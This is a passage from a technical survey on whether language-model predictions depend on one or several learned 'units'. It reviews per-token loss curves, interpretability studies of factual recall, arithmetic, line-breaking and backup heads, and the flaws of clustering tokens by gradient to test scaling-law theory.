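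This takes many runs, because if one run in ten learns a unit at a given size, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of ten runs will have it. Two hundred runs would include about twenty with the unit, enough to see whether their losses form a separate cluster. The losses should form two clusters for a single-unit token and three for the French-capital token. If some runs learned "capital" first and others "French city", we could also measure the loss with each unit alone, which is usually impossible from a single curve. An XOR token would still have only two clusters, because a run with one of its units does no better than a run with neither.

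Zhao and colleagues measured performance on whole tasks, most of which tested the networks on something unlike their training data, so their results do not show that ordinary tokens in natural text behave the same way. The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 Qwen versions had a single smooth peak, but that loss is an average over many tokens, so its distribution would look smooth whether or not the losses on each token formed clusters.

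### Larger collections of curves over training time

Training one model and saving it at many points takes much less compute than training many models, so the largest collections of token curves follow the loss over training time. These curves also have hundreds of points each instead of seven.

Noise is a smaller problem here. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a model with 124 million weights from five random seeds and recorded its loss on a million tokens at 222 points in each run. Sudden drops and rises in the loss on individual tokens tended to recur across runs. For a typical token, the smoothed loss curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to the curves of 99.93 per cent of other tokens.

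That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because two curves can be close just by having the same overall level, and tokens differ greatly in how predictable they are. The correlations between runs are better evidence. The correlation was 0.84 for the point at which a model learned a token, and 0.79 for the total amount by which the token's loss rose again at any stage. Much of the shape of a curve over training therefore depends on the token rather than the run. These results don't establish that the Pythia curves are reliable, because each point in those curves comes from a separately trained model.

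Earlier surveys sorted tokens by trend. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. They fitted a straight line to each token's loss curve and labelled the token as improving, worsening or stagnant. Only about 60 per cent of tokens received a label, because the method discards curves that waver too much. The method also cannot count units, because it would label a token as improving whether its loss dropped once or three times.

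Many of the curves do not fall steadily. When a 1.3-billion-weight OPT model got worse on a token over the last 90 per cent of its training, larger models tended to get worse on that token and then better. *Rho-1* (2024) reports that after a small model was trained further on mathematical web pages, its loss was higher on 12 per cent of about 320,000 tokens, though the change of material may explain part of that. Such tokens do not fit a simple staircase, in which each new unit lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. They could resemble the mixed NAND inputs, on which one unit raises the loss until the model learns the other.

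The nearest thing to a census is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They used more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion symbols of training text, and they released the curves of a million tokens. They followed the loss on each token along three axes: training steps, amount of data and model size. To each curve they fitted a single S-shaped drop,

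$$\ell(a) \approx \ell_{\text{post}} + \Delta\,[1 - \sigma(\lambda(a - \tau))], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $a$ is the position on the axis, $\tau$ is the centre of the drop, $\Delta$ is its size, $\lambda$ is its sharpness and $\ell_{\text{post}}$ is the loss afterwards. Averaged over all tokens, the fitted curves closely reproduced the measured mean loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that each token improves mainly in one concentrated event, and that the mean loss follows a power law because these events are spread over time in a power law.

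The formula can represent only one drop per token, which may explain why this appears to contradict Michaud and colleagues, who saw most tokens improve at several sizes. If a token falls from 2 bits to 1 and later from 1 to 0, the fit will either merge the two drops into one broad drop or follow one of them and treat the other as noise. The match with the mean loss doesn't rule this out, because errors on individual tokens can cancel in an average. Wang and colleagues describe the formula as a way to extract the dominant event from a noisy curve.

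Their own explanation also allows for multi-unit tokens. They suppose that a token may need several regularities of language, and that the model learns the token at about the time it learns the last of them:

$$\tau(x) \approx \max_{r \in R(x)} \tau(r),$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of regularities that token $x$ needs. This is joint dependence in its extreme form. Under this assumption, a million curves with one drop each would say nothing about how many units each token needs.

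In the same paper, for example, Wang and colleagues trained a network on artificial data consisting of arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, and measured the loss only on the final answer. The network learned shorter expressions first. Even on longer expressions, which require several operations, the loss on individual answers typically stayed flat and then fell in one concentrated drop. Since the network could already solve shorter expressions by then, it presumably had some of the necessary skills well before the loss fell.

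A smooth stretch of a loss curve can be equally misleading. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss on a token into several parts and finds that some of them change suddenly while the overall curve stays smooth.

### How common multi-unit tokens are

None of these studies measures how many units a token depends on, so any percentage for multi-unit tokens would be a guess. But if models learn in discrete units, multi-unit tokens are probably the majority. The Pythia curves typically show gradual or repeated improvement across model sizes, and most known faults of such curves lead to undercounting units. Michaud's seed test also suggests that some of the apparently single drops were less clean than they looked.

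The main reason for caution is noise, which can make a single-unit token appear to improve several times. Without noise, every single-unit token would have exactly one drop, as would some multi-unit tokens, so the share of tokens with one drop would be an upper limit on the share of single-unit tokens. Researchers could estimate that limit from the million curves that Wang and colleagues released by testing, for each token, whether two or three drops fit clearly better than one. A low limit would confirm that single-unit tokens are rare, at least over the range of training that the curves cover, but a high one would leave the question open, because loss curves alone cannot be used to distinguish tokens that need one unit from tokens that need several at once.

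## Evidence from inside models that several mechanisms serve one prediction

A loss curve shows how good a model's predictions are, but not how the model arrives at them. To find that out, researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace which components of a trained network contribute to an output, then disable or alter those components and observe the effect. Several components usually contribute to the predictions they have studied most closely, which involve facts, sums and line breaks. It is harder to establish whether those components are also separate units in the theory's sense.

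### Factual recall

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that Pythia-2.8b uses several processes, rather than a single fact lookup, to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". Pythia-2.8b belongs to the family of models whose token loss curves Michaud and colleagues plotted.

Pythia keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text, and the network's components add to it layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are blocks of neurons that process one position at a time. After the last layer, the model computes a logit for every possible next symbol from the finished vector at the final position. That step is very nearly linear, so each logit is a sum of contributions from individual components:

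$$\text{logit}(v) \approx \frac{1}{s}\sum_c u_v \cdot o_c ,$$

where $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added, $u_v$ is a fixed vector for symbol $v$, and $s$ is a scaling factor. Direct logit attribution treats each term of this sum as one component's direct contribution to the logit of one symbol. It ignores indirect effects, such as a component supplying information that a later component uses.

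A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so Chughtai and colleagues split each head's contribution into a part from the subject ("The Colosseum") and a part from the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

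With the MLPs, that makes four mechanisms:

- Subject heads raise the logits of things associated with the subject, such as Italy and Rome, largely regardless of the question. One of them raised "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads raise many countries at once, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- The MLPs at the final position also raise many countries, without favoring the right one.

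Most of these mechanisms cannot produce the correct answer alone, though some subject heads can. A relation head does not distinguish Italy from Spain, and a subject head may rank Rome or basketball above the country. The partial contributions are also visible in the full model's ranking. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranks France first, Belgium (another country) second, and Paris (another fact about the tower) third.

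Chughtai and colleagues call a process additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must independently raise the correct answer's logit relative to the average logit. Their effects on other tokens must differ in kind, so two copies of the same component don't qualify. Their contributions must also reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if one of them alone would have ranked another token first.

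"Additive" describes the logits here, whereas the additive dependence defined earlier describes the loss. Chughtai and colleagues' own toy example illustrates the difference. A classifier has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant of 1.5 favors "false". For the number 12, the results are:

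| Circuits present | Logit of "true" minus logit of "false" | Loss (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.5 | 1.701 | false |
| One | −0.5 | 0.974 | false |
| Both | +0.5 | 0.474 | true |

The logits rise in equal steps, but the loss falls by 0.727 and then by 0.500, so the dependence is mildly redundant. If we score answers only as right or wrong, the dependence looks joint, because the classifier is wrong until it has both circuits. The Colosseum prompt has much the same structure as the French-capital example, with one source of evidence for Italy and Rome and another for Italy and Spain. But Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism matters, so their results do not establish which kind of dependence the Colosseum prompt has.

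A model can also answer factual prompts correctly without recalling the fact. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues point out that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. They re-examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study recall. The model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorized.

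The two processes also seem to use different parts of the network. MLPs in the middle layers matter most on prompts that require exact recall, while late MLPs at the final position are critical on prompts that invite shortcuts or guesses. A model that has both the fact and the shortcut for Lindgren would probably show redundant dependence, since either gives the right answer. Saynova and colleagues did not test for this because they selected prompts that isolate one process at a time.

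### Parallel routes to a sum

Michaud and colleagues gave arithmetic as one example of a unit. Several groups have since studied how language models add, and most have found that the models use more than one mechanism.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed on an 18-layer model. An attribution graph shows how a model's internal features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. A feature is a pattern of activity that a separately trained tool has picked out. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel pathways. One adds rough values to get about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked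 how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its explanation can't be used to tell how many mechanisms were involved.

A simplified calculation shows how such pathways could combine. Suppose there are 200 equally likely answers, so the loss with neither pathway is 7.64 bits. The rough estimate alone narrows them to ten consecutive numbers, which leaves 3.32 bits. The last digit alone leaves 20 candidates, or 4.32 bits. Together they leave one candidate and no loss. The rough estimate removes 4.32 bits and the last digit removes 3.32, whichever comes first, so their effects on loss add exactly. Yet a model with only one pathway would get the sum right at most 10% of the time. Accuracy can therefore jump abruptly even when each pathway lowers the loss by a fixed amount.

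*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, describes a much finer division. They studied four models, mainly Meta's open model Llama3-8B, and found that about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to explain most of its arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule, which the researchers call a heuristic. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number. Each slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

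To test whether the model uses these heuristics, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Average accuracy on the prompts that the heuristic should help with fell from 95% to 66%. It did not fall further partly because some neurons don't respond to all the prompts that fit their rule, and partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Disabling neurons from several heuristics relevant to one prompt reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics.

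The model's mistakes also fit this picture of many small contributions. Prompts it got wrong had a larger number of relevant heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons together added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. Predicting the loss on a particular sum would therefore require knowing how strong the mechanisms are as well as which ones are present.

One component can also serve many tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. These neurons fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum for one repeating period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside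 a Neural Network* explains that the model computes separate remainders for 6 + 8 after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on.

The remainder after division by 10 determines the remainders by 2 and 5, so those clusters would be redundant if the model's representations were perfectly precise. Goodfire, the company where much of the work took place, suspects that the model needs them because its representations for long periods are imprecise. The smaller remainders would help distinguish neighbouring numbers. Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete", because the researchers had to amplify the signals to many times their natural strength to change the answer.

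There is better evidence that adding the numbers and converting the sum into a month are separate steps. Feucht and colleagues took the internal state from a months question and inserted it into an ordinary addition prompt. With the state from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14. When the state came from a months question the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", it still output the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The model could therefore add correctly and still fail to convert the result, at least for those inputs. This is joint dependence if the sum doesn't improve the prediction until the model can convert it, though a model could also use a partial conversion.

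### Line breaking as a test of what counts as one unit

In text with a fixed maximum line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. This looks like a single skill, and Michaud and colleagues' gradient clustering put such line breaks in one group. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks in prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

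The model receives no character counts, so it adds up the lengths of the symbols since the last newline and infers the maximum line width from earlier lines. It compares the two to estimate how many characters remain, then compares that estimate with the length of the likely next word. If the word will not fit, it predicts a newline.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the number of characters so far, each active over a range of counts. On one word, for example, a feature for about 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65 were both active. They also averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold because the character count alone gives the position along it.

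The model uses this representation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain the curve, the loss rose sharply on newlines and changed little elsewhere. Replacing the vector for one count with the vector for another changed whether the model predicted a newline.

The count can be described as one curve or as ten features, and neither description is more correct. Two or three neighbouring features are enough to locate a position on the curve, just as two nearby milestones locate a car on a road. The researchers' tool learns collections of features called dictionaries. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in similar ways, which suggests that the division is not an artifact of the tool. But the number of features does not show how the model learned to count.

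The theory treats two parts as separate units if a model can have one without the other. For example, a model might first learn to count up to 40 characters and later extend the range to 80. These would be two units, each with its own use frequency, and a token near the start of a line would not depend on the second. If training produces the whole curve at once, counting is one unit. Gurnee and colleagues studied a finished model, so their results leave both possibilities open.

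A third possibility is that the model's character count improves gradually. Several attention heads build the count together. Five in the first layer predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (where 1 is perfect), and eleven in the first two layers reach 0.97. Even after the second layer, the best estimates read from the model were typically off by about five characters. If training gradually reduces that error, the model doesn't acquire counting at any particular moment, and there is no correct answer to whether counting is one unit or ten.

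The newline token is easier to classify. Predicting it depends on both counting and predicting the next word, and a model can surely do much of one without the other. In the researchers' main example, the feature with the most influence on the newline receives its strongest inputs from a feature for the approaching line limit and one for the planned word "aluminum". If the units are real, the newline depends on more than one of them, even if counting is a single unit. The dependence is probably partly joint, because the number of characters remaining, eight in this case, helps somewhat by itself but helps more in combination with the length of the next word.

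Three attention heads together estimate the remaining space. Each compares the current position with the line width at a different offset. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and only the sum of all three separates every distance clearly.

These results come from one model, and the small Pythia model in which Michaud and colleagues found their cluster may work differently. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts newlines. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so this finding is consistent with a fixed learning order within one family, but comparisons between families are unreliable evidence about that order.

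### Backup components and self-repair

Ablation, or disabling a component, can miss a mechanism that has a substitute, as with the OR gates of Chen and colleagues. In the earlier redundant example, removing either unit alone raises the loss by only 0.046 nats, while removing both raises it by 0.691. The two separate increases add up to about 13 per cent of the increase from removing both.

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues found substitutes of this kind in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied sentences about Mary and John like those that Chen and colleagues later used. Certain attention heads copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. The researchers called the replacements backup heads.

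McGrath and colleagues (2023) found a similar response in a larger model. When they disabled one attention layer, another layer partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, though the more general term is self-repair. A backup that works only after another component is disabled is especially hard to find, because its contribution measured by direct logit attribution on an intact run is also close to zero.

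By the definition used here, a token depends on a unit if adding that unit to some possible set of units lowers the loss. A token can therefore depend on a backup head that normally does nothing, because adding the backup lowers the loss when the main head is missing. But if models never pass through a set without the main head as they learn, the backup has no effect on the token's loss curve. In that case, ablation can reveal a mechanism that matters for the model's robustness but not for its scaling.

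Self-repair can occur without a second mechanism. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, reports that part of the recovery comes from the scaling factor in the final step of the network. This factor depends on the overall size of the vector it scales, so removing one head's output can amplify the contributions of all the others. The paper also found self-repair on ordinary training text, where it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. A small effect from ablation is therefore a reason to look for redundancy, but researchers have to disable components in combination to confirm it.

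### From components to units

Most of this evidence comes from prompts that researchers selected because the model does well on them. Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations, and kept only those for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten predictions. To locate the components that do arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues used problems that the model solves correctly and whose numbers are each a single token. Selecting prompts this way makes the mechanisms easier to see, but we can't use the results to estimate how many tokens in ordinary text rely on several mechanisms.

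Evidence that a task involves several mechanisms also does not show that any single prediction depends on several. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on interleaved sequences of measurements, each with its own label. To resume an earlier sequence, a model has to use the label to predict the first item. From the second item on, it can predict each item from the one before it. The two predictions relied on completely distinct circuits, and the models learned to predict the second item much earlier in training than the first. The task therefore involves two mechanisms, but each may serve a different token.

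The study by Daniels and colleagues has an advantage over most of the others because it follows mechanisms through training. Nikankin and colleagues also tracked mechanisms this way, for arithmetic in Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually over that period, as one would expect if sums depend on many units that arrive at different times. But they counted a neuron as having a heuristic once its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern. A neuron that improved slowly would cross that threshold at a particular step, just as one that changed suddenly would, so the result does not show that any heuristic was learned all at once.

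Components can also become stronger after they first appear. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B sharpened the repeating number representations the model already had. A component that varies in strength does not fit easily into a theory in which a model either has a unit or lacks it.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as one mechanism. For addition, Lindsey and colleagues describe two pathways, Nikankin and colleagues describe thousands of neurons with simple rules, and Feucht and colleagues describe 28 neurons in a few clusters. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a single algorithm that manipulates numbers arranged along a helix. These studies examine different models, but they also describe them at different levels, so all four accounts could be partly right about the same network.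 To count units from any of these accounts, researchers would have to show that a model can learn one part without the others, and that learning that part alone changes the loss on the token.

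## How clustering by gradient misplaces multi-unit tokens

Researchers have traced mechanisms by hand for only a few kinds of prediction, and they had to choose in advance which behavior to explain. Michaud and colleagues developed a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients to find units automatically in ordinary text. It sorts tokens into groups, each meant to contain the tokens that rely on one unit. Because this is hard clustering, each token goes into exactly one group, and a token that relies on two units has no correct group.

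### From gradients to clusters

Sorting tokens by the symbol to be predicted would not find units, because a model can predict the same symbol for different reasons. Sorting by the last few symbols of the context would not work either, because a prediction often depends on text much further back. Michaud and colleagues therefore sort tokens by their gradients, in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each token $i$.
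2. Normalise it, which means dividing it by its own length: $\hat g_i = g_i / |g_i|$. Every gradient now has length 1, and only its direction matters.
3. For each pair of tokens, compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij} = \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j$. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Convert the cosine into an angular similarity, $s_{ij} = 1 - \arccos(c_{ij})/\pi$, which runs from 0 to 1. Gradients at right angles score 0.5.
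5. Apply spectral clustering. This technique treats the similarities as the strengths of links between tokens, uses the main patterns in those links to give each token a short list of coordinates, and then groups tokens with similar coordinates. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

A gradient has one entry for every weight, so these computations require a lot of computing resources. Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest of their seven Pythia models. They left out its embedding weights because gradients there may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. They chose 10,000 tokens from the test portion of the Pile, all with a model loss below 0.1 nats, and typically sorted them into 400 clusters averaging 25 tokens each.

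They also removed tokens that completed a three-symbol sequence found earlier in the context, which a model can predict by copying. Such tokens are very common, and in early experiments the method had trouble grouping them together. This is a warning sign because the attention heads that do this copying are among the better candidates for a discrete unit, since other researchers had found that these heads emerge abruptly during training. Perhaps copying tokens share one unit but differ in the others they use, so their gradients point in different directions.

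Many of the resulting clusters make sense. One contains numbers that continue a sequence, and another contains line breaks in fixed-width text. Most clusters involve predicting a single symbol, usually for a recognizable reason. Others are less distinct, and Michaud and colleagues did not report how many of the 400 were coherent.

They also tried the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contains "time" after "Once upon a", and another contains commas after phrases such as "All of a sudden". A third contains nouns that appeared earlier in the story. To predict one of these nouns, a model presumably has to work out both that a noun comes next and which noun it is, so this cluster may represent a combination of units.

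The way gradients are calculated probably helps explain why so many clusters involve one symbol. The calculation works backwards from the output, so the gradient in the last layers depends directly on which symbol was correct. The gradients for two commas therefore have something in common even if the model predicted the commas for different reasons. Conversely, if a model uses one unit to predict many symbols, the tokens that rely on it may be spread across many clusters.

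### What the low-loss filter selects

Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that assuming one unit per token was "likely unrealistic". They set the loss limit of 0.1 nats partly to reduce this problem, because they suspected that tokens with very low loss are more likely to depend on a single unit. They also reasoned that if a model cannot predict a token, there is no mechanism by which to sort that token.

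The second reason is sound, because a gradient describes how to improve a prediction, which is not always the same as how the model made it. In the French-capital example, suppose each unit has one adjustable weight, the amount it adds to the logits. Strengthening the "French city" unit lowers the loss at a rate equal to the probability that remains on Rome and Leeds, which are not French. For the "capital" unit, the rate is the probability that remains on Lyon and Leeds, which are not capitals. If the model has both units, each rate is 0.047, so the gradient reflects both equally. If the model has only "French city", the rates are 0.047 for that unit and 0.5 for "capital", so the gradient points almost entirely towards the unit that the model lacks.

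The filter excludes that misleading case, since the loss with one unit is 0.742 nats. But with both units the loss is 0.097 nats, so the filter keeps a token that depends on two units. It selects tokens for which the model has already learned most of the mechanisms needed to predict them. In a small model, those probably include fewer tokens that depend on many units at once. They also include tokens with redundant units, because a low loss is more likely when several mechanisms support the same answer.

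The filter also excludes the tokens that account for most of the mean loss, so even perfect clusters would describe only the tokens that matter least to the scaling law.

### A gradient that points between two clusters

Let $a$ and $b$ be the normalised gradients of tokens that use only unit A or only unit B, and suppose they are at right angles. A token that uses both equally has the gradient

$$\hat g = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat g\cdot a = \hat g\cdot b = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71 .$$

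A token that uses units A and B equally has an angular similarity of 0.75 with both the A tokens and the B tokens, so its gradient gives no basis for assigning it to either group. If unit A contributes three times as much as unit B, the token's cosine similarity is 0.95 with the A tokens and 0.32 with the B tokens. The token will then probably join the A cluster, which leaves its use of B uncounted.

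The similarities get weaker as tokens use more units. A token that uses ten units equally has a cosine of 0.32 with the direction of each. Two such tokens that share only one unit have a cosine of 0.1 and an angular similarity of 0.53, barely above the 0.5 for unrelated tokens.

Other hard clustering methods have the same weakness. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) discusses sparse subspace clustering, which assumes that each data point belongs to one of several simple regions. A point that combines several regions "breaks the affinity matrix" (the table of similarities), or at least changes what the table means. Sorting tokens by their loss curves has a similar problem. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* points out that a token may improve in step with one set of tokens early in training and with another later.

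To see the effect on cluster sizes, suppose that out of 100 tokens, 40 use only unit A, 40 use only unit B and 20 use both. Each unit then serves 60 tokens.

| What happens to the 20 tokens that use both | Cluster sizes | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| They split evenly | 50 and 50 | Both units seem less used than they are |
| They all join the A cluster | 60 and 40 | B seems less used than A |
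| They form their own cluster | 40, 40 and 20 | A third unit seems to exist |
| They link everything into one cluster | 100 | Two units seem to be one |

No hard clustering can give the right answer here, because the two use counts add up to 120 and the cluster sizes always add up to 100. The result also depends partly on how many clusters the researcher requests. Requesting few encourages merging, while requesting many leaves room for a separate "A and B" cluster.

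*UCS* (2026) sorts examples to choose good ones for prompts. It rejects the simple rule of assigning each example to its strongest component, because the rule discards combinations and a few heavily used components distort the count of types.

### Redundant units and very small gradients

Normalisation causes a different problem on tokens that a model predicts very well. In the earlier example with two redundant units, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong candidate, which is 0.5 with neither unit, 0.047 with one and 0.002 with both. As more mechanisms support the right answer, each has less loss left to reduce, and the gradient shrinks.

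Dividing by the length makes a tiny gradient as long as any other. This is a sensible way to compare gradients by direction alone, and *Gradient Atoms* (2026), which describes each gradient as a sum of several parts, also does it. With only two candidates, normalising would do no harm, because the direction stays the same however small the gradient gets. But real predictions have many candidates, and the units in question may have no effect on some of them.

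Suppose the correct symbol has one main rival, and two redundant units each lower the rival's logit by 3. There is also a stray candidate that neither unit affects, 1 per cent as likely as the correct symbol. A separate weight controls its logit. Now compare two tokens that rely on the same two units but have different stray candidates:

| Units in place | Probability of main rival | Probability of stray candidate | Loss (nats) | Cosine between the two tokens |
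|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

The two gradients are almost identical with one unit in place but look nearly unrelated with both, although the tokens share both units. The two units have removed almost all the loss they can, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the stray candidates. This remainder is noise for the purpose of finding units, but normalisation scales it up to full length. All of these tokens would pass the 0.1-nat filter.

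A single very strong unit would have the same effect, so this problem is not limited to multi-unit tokens. But redundancy makes it more likely, and the filter favors the tokens where it occurs.

### Mixed clusters in real models

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tests several variants of the method on the same small model, Pythia-70M. It groups tokens by gradients, internal activity or a combination of the two, then traces which internal features contributed to the predictions in each cluster. The paper describes two clusters that each seemed to represent one mechanism but involved several.

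In one of these clusters, the model predicts "to" before a verb. It uses one mechanism after words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another after an object, as in "They asked us to". The clustering seems to have merged the two because both predict "to".

In the other cluster, the model continues a numbered sequence. Some features advance many different numbers and letters by one step. Others respond to a particular repeated pattern, such as chapter headings in which the last number was 3. The two kinds together predict 4, so this looks like an "A and B" cluster. One of Michaud and colleagues' best examples of a unit is also a cluster of continued number sequences, and it may well be a combination too.

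These two examples come from thousands of clusters, so they do not show how often clusters are mixed. The researchers also did not test whether a model can learn one of the mechanisms without the other, and that test would be needed to count the mechanisms as separate units.

A newer method has a similar limitation, although its theory explicitly allows for mixtures. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, an even smaller model. They estimated how each attention head would respond if a particular token had slightly more weight in the training data, and clustered 780,000 tokens by these responses. They found 510 clusters, which separated, for example, asterisks used for multiplication from those used for emphasis.

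In their theory, a token's response is a weighted sum of the model's responses to many patterns in the data. A cluster forms when many tokens share one dominant pattern. But their algorithm puts each token in at most one cluster, so it can record the token's dominant pattern but not the others.

Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of several features. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. They warn against reading too much into this number, because a token with several overlapping patterns may match a feature for only one of them, or may be in a cluster that represents a different pattern.

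They also found fewer clusters in larger Pythia models, between 241 and 358. They suggest this may be because larger models respond to more patterns, which blurs the boundaries between clusters. If so, hard clustering works less well as models acquire more units. But the responses of larger models are also harder to estimate, and the distances between those responses are noisier, which might also explain the drop.

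Hard clustering makes more sense when each item has a single source. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sorts training examples into "modes", such as the search algorithm a solution follows, by clustering their gradients. A solution that follows one algorithm throughout belongs in one group, but most tokens in ordinary text probably don't belong in just one.

### What the cluster sizes can show

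Michaud and colleagues also used the clusters to test the theory's claim about use frequencies. They ranked the clusters by size and plotted size against rank on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line. If cluster sizes reflect use frequencies, the slope should be $-(\alpha+1)$. The Pythia exponent, $\alpha = 0.083$, gives an expected slope of about −1.08.

The slope of a single curve depends on the number of clusters requested and the part of the curve measured. The researchers therefore drew curves for many numbers of clusters and measured the slope of their outer edge between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was −1.24, which they judged compatible with the theory because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

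They tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where the correct groups are known. They trained a network with 500 neurons and clustered 10,000 inputs that it answered almost perfectly. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than those from different subtasks. The clusters gave a slope of about −1.1, but the true slope was −1.4.

Every input in that task depends on one unit, so multi-unit tokens cannot explain the error. It is ordinary clustering error, since each input has a correct group and the method sometimes assigns it to a different one.

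To study this error, Michaud and colleagues generated artificial gradients for 1,000 groups, scattering each group's members randomly around a centre. The version that looked most like the Pythia results was so noisy that two members of the same group have an expected cosine of only 0.2. An equal mixture of two groups would have a cosine of 0.14 with members of either. When they varied the true slope, the estimates were off by around 0.2, and their stated uncertainty comes from this result.

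More tokens or cleaner gradients could reduce ordinary clustering error, but they would not help with a token that belongs in two groups. Even with perfect gradients, the way the method places such tokens can change the slope. For example, suppose every token uses two units, drawn independently from a distribution with a slope of −1.08. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the cluster sizes would then have these slopes:

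| How the method places each token | Slope |
|---|---|
| With either of its units at random | −1.08 |
| With the more common unit | −1.17 |
| With the rarer unit | −0.96 |
| In a separate cluster for each pair of units | −0.90 |

In this example, misplacement alone can make the slope up to 0.18 shallower or 0.09 steeper. It can also make every cluster size wrong without changing the slope, so a correct slope would not show that tokens are single-unit.

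The agreement with theory is also weaker than the small gap between slopes of −1.24 and −1.08 suggests. The exponent in the scaling law is the steepness of the slope minus 1, so the measured slope of −1.24 implies an exponent of 0.24, almost three times the value measured on Pythia. With an exponent of 0.24, ten times as many weights would reduce the loss by 42 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the Pythia exponent. An uncertainty of 0.2 around the measured slope allows anything from 9 to 64 per cent, so few plausible results would have contradicted the theory.

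The parity test gives another reason for doubt, because the method made the slope too shallow there but steeper than expected on Pythia. Correcting the Pythia slope by the same 0.3 would give −1.54, which is further from the prediction. This correction is not reliable either, since the bias may well differ between a parity network and a language model. But if the true slope for language is −1.08, the method made it look steeper than the parity slope when it is actually much shallower.

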